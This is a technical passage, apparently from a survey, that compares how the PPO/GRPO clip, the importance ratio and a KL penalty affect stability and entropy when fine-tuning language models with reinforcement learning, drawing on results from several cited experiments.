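In the main test in preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a Llama-7B model to be a helpful and harmless assistant, taking two gradient steps per batch. They first turned off clipping for both the policy and the value model. They then also removed the ratio and computed advantages from the full reward of each response, without the value model's intermediate predictions, which turns PPO into a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Neither change reduced the reward, and removing the clip, if anything, improved it slightly.

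This fits their clip fraction of under 5%. With two steps per batch, that figure reflects one unclipped step, so small steps better explain these runs.

The plain policy gradient also beat PPO in the paper's final evaluation, in which GPT-4 compared each model's responses with reference responses. The policy gradient won 70.4% of comparisons on summaries, and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue with Llama, the win rates were 52.3% and 32.0%, respectively. The missing clip probably explains little of this gap. PPO did worse the more it relied on the value model's predictions, and the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers less than half as long as the policy-gradient model's, which averaged 39.1 tokens.

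These runs also kept another limit, a KL penalty. The training program subtracted

β · log(probability of the response under the current model / its probability under the initial model)

from each response's reward, with β = 0.10 for dialogue and 0.03 for summaries. When the model has come to favor a response much more than it did at the start, that response earns less. The penalty therefore limits the total distance from the starting model, whereas the clip limits movement within one round. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, because the text loses coherence without it. Their result shows that PPO can do without the clip when a KL penalty is in place.

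### Removing the clip and the ratio weight separately

The importance ratio enters a token's gradient twice, through the mask m and through the weight r. Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn to find out which one keeps training stable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown for 300 steps without a KL penalty, using 128 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and two updates per rollout. They also removed both in 500-step runs.

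| | Clip kept | Clip removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio weight kept | stable (ordinary GRPO) | unstable |
| Ratio weight removed | stable, marginally slower improvement | unstable |

Removing the importance weight r changes little because r is close to 1 for nearly every token. Without the weight, the gradient estimate becomes biased even for a single token, but the error is proportional to r − 1. Training also stayed stable without it in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

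This result bears on the argument in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the ratio weights how much each token counts. With two updates per rollout, the weights are too similar for this to matter much. They should differ more with sixteen, but the experiments that removed only the weight did not test that many.

In the lower right cell, training failed even though every token had a weight of 1 instead of its ratio. This rules out the explanation that, without a clip, a few tokens with ratios of 10 or 100 cause the instability by dominating the gradient. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues copied the objective of GPG, a published method with neither ratio nor clip, and training collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps in both runs. A sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilized it.

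So the mask mattered in these runs, although it could act only in the second of every two updates and probably affected few tokens. In their Countdown run with GSPO, the clip removed 1.6% of training tokens, or about 3% of those in the second update. GRPO probably clipped a much smaller share, since GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO in the comparison by Zheng, Liu and colleagues.

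Masking so few tokens could still matter because of occasional bad steps. If the first update of a round changes the model far more than usual, many tokens leave the clip range before the second update. The clip masks the tokens that moved in the direction of their advantage and keeps the gradient of those that moved against it, so the second update partly reverses the damage. If this happens in only a few rounds, the average clip fraction stays low. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require step-by-step clip fractions from just before a collapse, in runs with and without the clip.

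### Runs in which the clip cannot act

With one update per rollout, the clip fraction is always zero, so deleting the clip would change nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO this way on Countdown for 800 steps, using all 128 prompts in one update. The reward rose at first and then collapsed, and the policy ended far from the initial model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also degraded sharply late in training on mathematics problems.

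The runs with two updates per rollout take twice as many steps over the same data at the same learning rate, so they should move the model more per round, yet they were more stable. This suggests that the clip stabilized them. But numerical mismatch from the sampling engine may also have contributed to the collapse on Countdown, since it degraded the one-step run by Zhong, Ling and colleagues, which had no ratio or clip.

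Training with one plain gradient step per batch and no clip does not always fail. The on-policy baseline of Li, Zhou and Lan trained this way and improved on Countdown, although the run lasted only 40 steps and could have ended before a late collapse.

Zhang and colleagues propose LGPO, a replacement limit that works with one update. It drops the ratio and ignores any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current model. It remained stable for 800 steps in the one-update setting. This filter, mentioned earlier, removed about 15 times as many training tokens as GSPO's clip.

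Training stability depended on which tokens were removed, not only on how many. Discarding responses at random, at the same rate as LGPO, made training collapse within 100 steps. Training also collapsed when the filter applied only to responses with positive advantage, which kept the gradients of the negative-advantage responses that LGPO would have removed. Those responses supplied 45.1% of the tokens that LGPO removed. In them, the model was confident and wrong, and the update lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including the correct ones.

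The ratio clip acts on such tokens only after the damage has begun, because it can't mask a token with negative advantage until the token has lost a fifth of its probability. This masking can affect the logged ratio only if there are at least three updates per rollout. LGPO mostly removes tokens that the ratio clip rarely affects, because tokens outside the clip range tend to be unlikely.

The mathematical argument for LGPO is weaker than these experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one outcome of probability p changes by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

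δ² / (2p(1 − p))

For a probability change of 0.01, the lower bound is 0.0002 at p = 0.5 and about 0.005 at p = 0.99, so they conclude that updates on very likely responses are the most disruptive. But the measurements of ratio variance suggest that training shifts the log-odds of all tokens, rather than their probabilities, by similar amounts. A small log-odds shift d changes the probability by about p(1 − p)d, which turns the bound into ½·p(1 − p)·d². For d = 0.1, this is 0.00125 at p = 0.5 and only 0.00005 at p = 0.99. Under that assumption, updates on likely tokens are the least disruptive, and the filter must work for another reason, such as the repeated penalties on correct tokens in failed answers.

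### Four updates per batch with a mismatched sampler

Li, Zhou and Lan also ran PPO with and without the clip under the quantized and stale samplers described earlier. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, three times per setting. PPO took four updates per batch and the plain policy gradient took one. The deviation is again expressed as a multiple of the divergence between two independent runs without mismatch.

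| Sampler | Method | Deviation at step 20 | Deviation at step 40 | Accuracy at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | Plain policy gradient | 1.6 | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| Quantized | PPO without clip | 314 | 336 | 0.0% |
| Quantized | PPO with clip | 7.5 | 14.3 | 26.2% |
| Stale | Plain policy gradient | 178 | 345 | 0.2% |
| Stale | PPO without clip | 466 | 534 | 0.0% |
| Stale | PPO with clip | 817 | 699 | 0.0% |

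The clip restrained the steps most clearly with the quantized sampler, where it cut the final deviation from 336 to about 14. Four clipped updates gave nearly the same deviation and accuracy as one unclipped update, as if the clip had cancelled most of the effect of the other three.

The clip fraction was probably not low. The trainer used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻², and when the sampler was accurate, 40 single steps at that rate raised accuracy by 38 points. Steps that large should put many tokens outside the clip range after the first update.

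The clip did not help with the stale sampler, because PPO recomputed the denominator before each batch and the accumulated lag never entered the ratio. The deviation was larger with the clip than without it, but this difference means little because neither model solved any test problems. The order depends little on how one averages the three runs. Averaging the ratio from each run gives 804 with the clip and 718 without it for the stale sampler, and 19.5 with the clip and 429 without it for the quantized one.

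Marek and Ryabinin computed their ratios from the sampler's own logged probabilities and found that PPO kept training with a stale sampler. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to the ratio's denominator. Their DLC method, which clips against the sampler's weights, had a deviation of only 1.9 at step 40. This supports their explanation, although DLC changes more than the denominator.

### How each limit changes entropy

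Even a clip that does not affect accuracy can change how the model behaves. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* isolates this effect with rewards that carry no information. In the first set of experiments, each response to a school mathematics problem earned 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, so any consistent change in the model must come from the training method.

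An unclipped policy gradient averages to zero under random rewards, because each token is as likely to receive a positive advantage as an equally large negative one. The clip breaks this balance because tokens with importance ratios above 1 + ε keep their gradient only if their advantage is negative, and tokens with ratios below 1 − ε keep it only if their advantage is positive.

The average gradient comes entirely from out-of-range tokens and pushes them back toward their old probabilities. The upper and lower clip limits affect entropy in opposite ways because out-of-range tokens are mostly rare. When a rare token's probability has risen above the upper limit, lowering it shifts probability mostly to tokens that are already likely, which reduces entropy. Raising the probability of a rare token that has fallen below the lower limit increases entropy.

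For an idealized update called the natural policy gradient, the paper derives the change in entropy at one position to first order. It is proportional to

p · (u_low − H) − q · (u_high − H)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the current model draws a token whose ratio is below the lower limit or above the upper one. H is the entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens the model draws. The terms u_low and u_high are the same average taken only over tokens below the lower limit or above the upper one, respectively. Both brackets are positive when out-of-range tokens are less likely than usual for that position. This need not hold, but the estimates were always positive when a Qwen and a Llama model were trained with random rewards. Because p and q are out-of-range shares, a program that logs only the masked share does not give them directly.

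With ε = 0.2 on both sides, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. The log-normal model suggests this happened because more tokens cross the upper limit than the lower one. For tokens with probability 0.05 in the invented batch, at κ = 0.1, 3.0% of those drawn from the current model have ratios above 1.2 and 0.8% have ratios below 0.8. The shares differ because 1.2 is closer to 1 than 0.8 is on a logarithmic scale, and because drawing from the current model gives more weight to tokens whose probability has risen. A lower limit of about 0.84 would make the two shares equal. This is consistent with the experiments, in which tightening the lower limit offset the fall in entropy.

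These runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 512 split into optimizer batches of 256, so the steps were small and the clip fraction was probably low. Entropy still fell steadily in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. A clip that rarely acts can therefore have a lasting effect if its bias always has the same sign.

The second set of experiments rewarded correct answers and switched off one limit at a time, by setting ε to 1 for the lower limit or to infinity for the upper one. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it, as the theory predicts. Without the upper limit, entropy fell when the lower limit's ε was 0.2, stayed roughly constant at 0.15, and could grow out of control at smaller values.

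Average accuracy was about the same in all these settings. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell during training with the standard limits, but not with limits that kept entropy higher. A researcher who compares only average reward in an ablation could therefore conclude that the clip has no effect and miss the change in the variety of answers.

Whether entropy rises or falls may depend on the number of updates. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on Countdown with 8 and 16 updates per rollout, and the runs with 16 ended as follows.

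| Method, 16 updates per rollout | Final reward | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the clip | 0.66 | 2.21 |
| LGPO, no ratio or clip | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| LGPO filter added to clipped GRPO | 0.70 | 1.64 |

The clipped runs had the highest entropy, although the formula predicts that equal limits lower it. Real rewards, many successive steps or the clip itself could explain this, but no run removed the clip without adding the filter, so the experiment can't show which is responsible. Adding the ratio and the clip to LGPO reduced the reward from 0.76 to 0.70, so at this depth they seem to hurt performance when another limit is already in place.

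### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in several ways at once.

| Run without an active clip | KL penalty | Advantage divided by group standard deviation | Learning rate | Updates per rollout | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO, dialogue | β = 0.10 | no (value model) | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 2 epochs | no loss, perhaps a slight gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO, Countdown | none | yes | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 300 steps | unstable |
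| Zhang and colleagues, Dr. GRPO, Countdown | none | no | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 300 steps | reward 0.73, against 0.74 with the clip |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO, Countdown | none | yes | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 800 steps | collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO, Countdown | 0.001 | yes | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | over 800 steps | collapse near step 900 |
| Li, Zhou and Lan, PPO, quantized sampler, Countdown | — | no | 10⁻² (plain gradient descent) | 4 | 40 steps | accuracy 0%, against 26.2% with the clip |

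The KL penalty is the best-supported explanation for the difference between preference training and GRPO. The preference runs had a penalty, and a strong enough one rescued the GPG-style objective. The weak penalty in the one-update GRPO run did not prevent collapse. Its coefficient of 0.001 can't be compared directly with the β of 0.10 that Ahmadian and colleagues used, because they subtracted the penalty from a learned reward model's score, and the scale of that score determines how much a given β matters.

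Large steps explain why the clip mattered so much in Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments. Step size doesn't explain why the preference runs and GRPO on Countdown gave different results, because both used the same learning rate and the same number of updates per rollout.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Dr. GRPO's stability to smaller updates, because it omits GRPO's division of advantages by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight responses per group, that division multiplies advantages by 2 when four responses are correct and by about 3 when only one is. But they trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so doubling every advantage would barely change the update. They use the same property of Adam elsewhere to explain how tokens with tiny gradients can still move. The division does change the relative weight of groups, by a factor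 of up to 1.5 in this example. That may be enough to affect stability, but it is a different explanation from update size.

The balance can shift much more if the reward includes partial credit. Suppose seven responses earn 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and one badly formatted response earns 0. After normalization, the badly formatted response has an advantage of about −2.6, the same as a single wrong answer alongside seven correct ones. Dr. GRPO would give it −0.09.

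Preference training uses a learned score that varies continuously as its reward, while a program can check Countdown answers. None of these experiments changed only the reward type, so its effect is unknown.

Some collapses appear late, so a short run can miss them. The GPG-style runs failed after 120 to 180 steps, and the one-update GRPO runs failed later, so they needed up to 800 steps. The dialogue runs by Ahmadian and colleagues were probably shorter than either. If their two epochs were two passes over about 112,000 prompts in batches of 2,048, they had about 110 rounds of sampling. Dr. GRPO was stable without the clip for 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would stay stable for longer or with one update per rollout.
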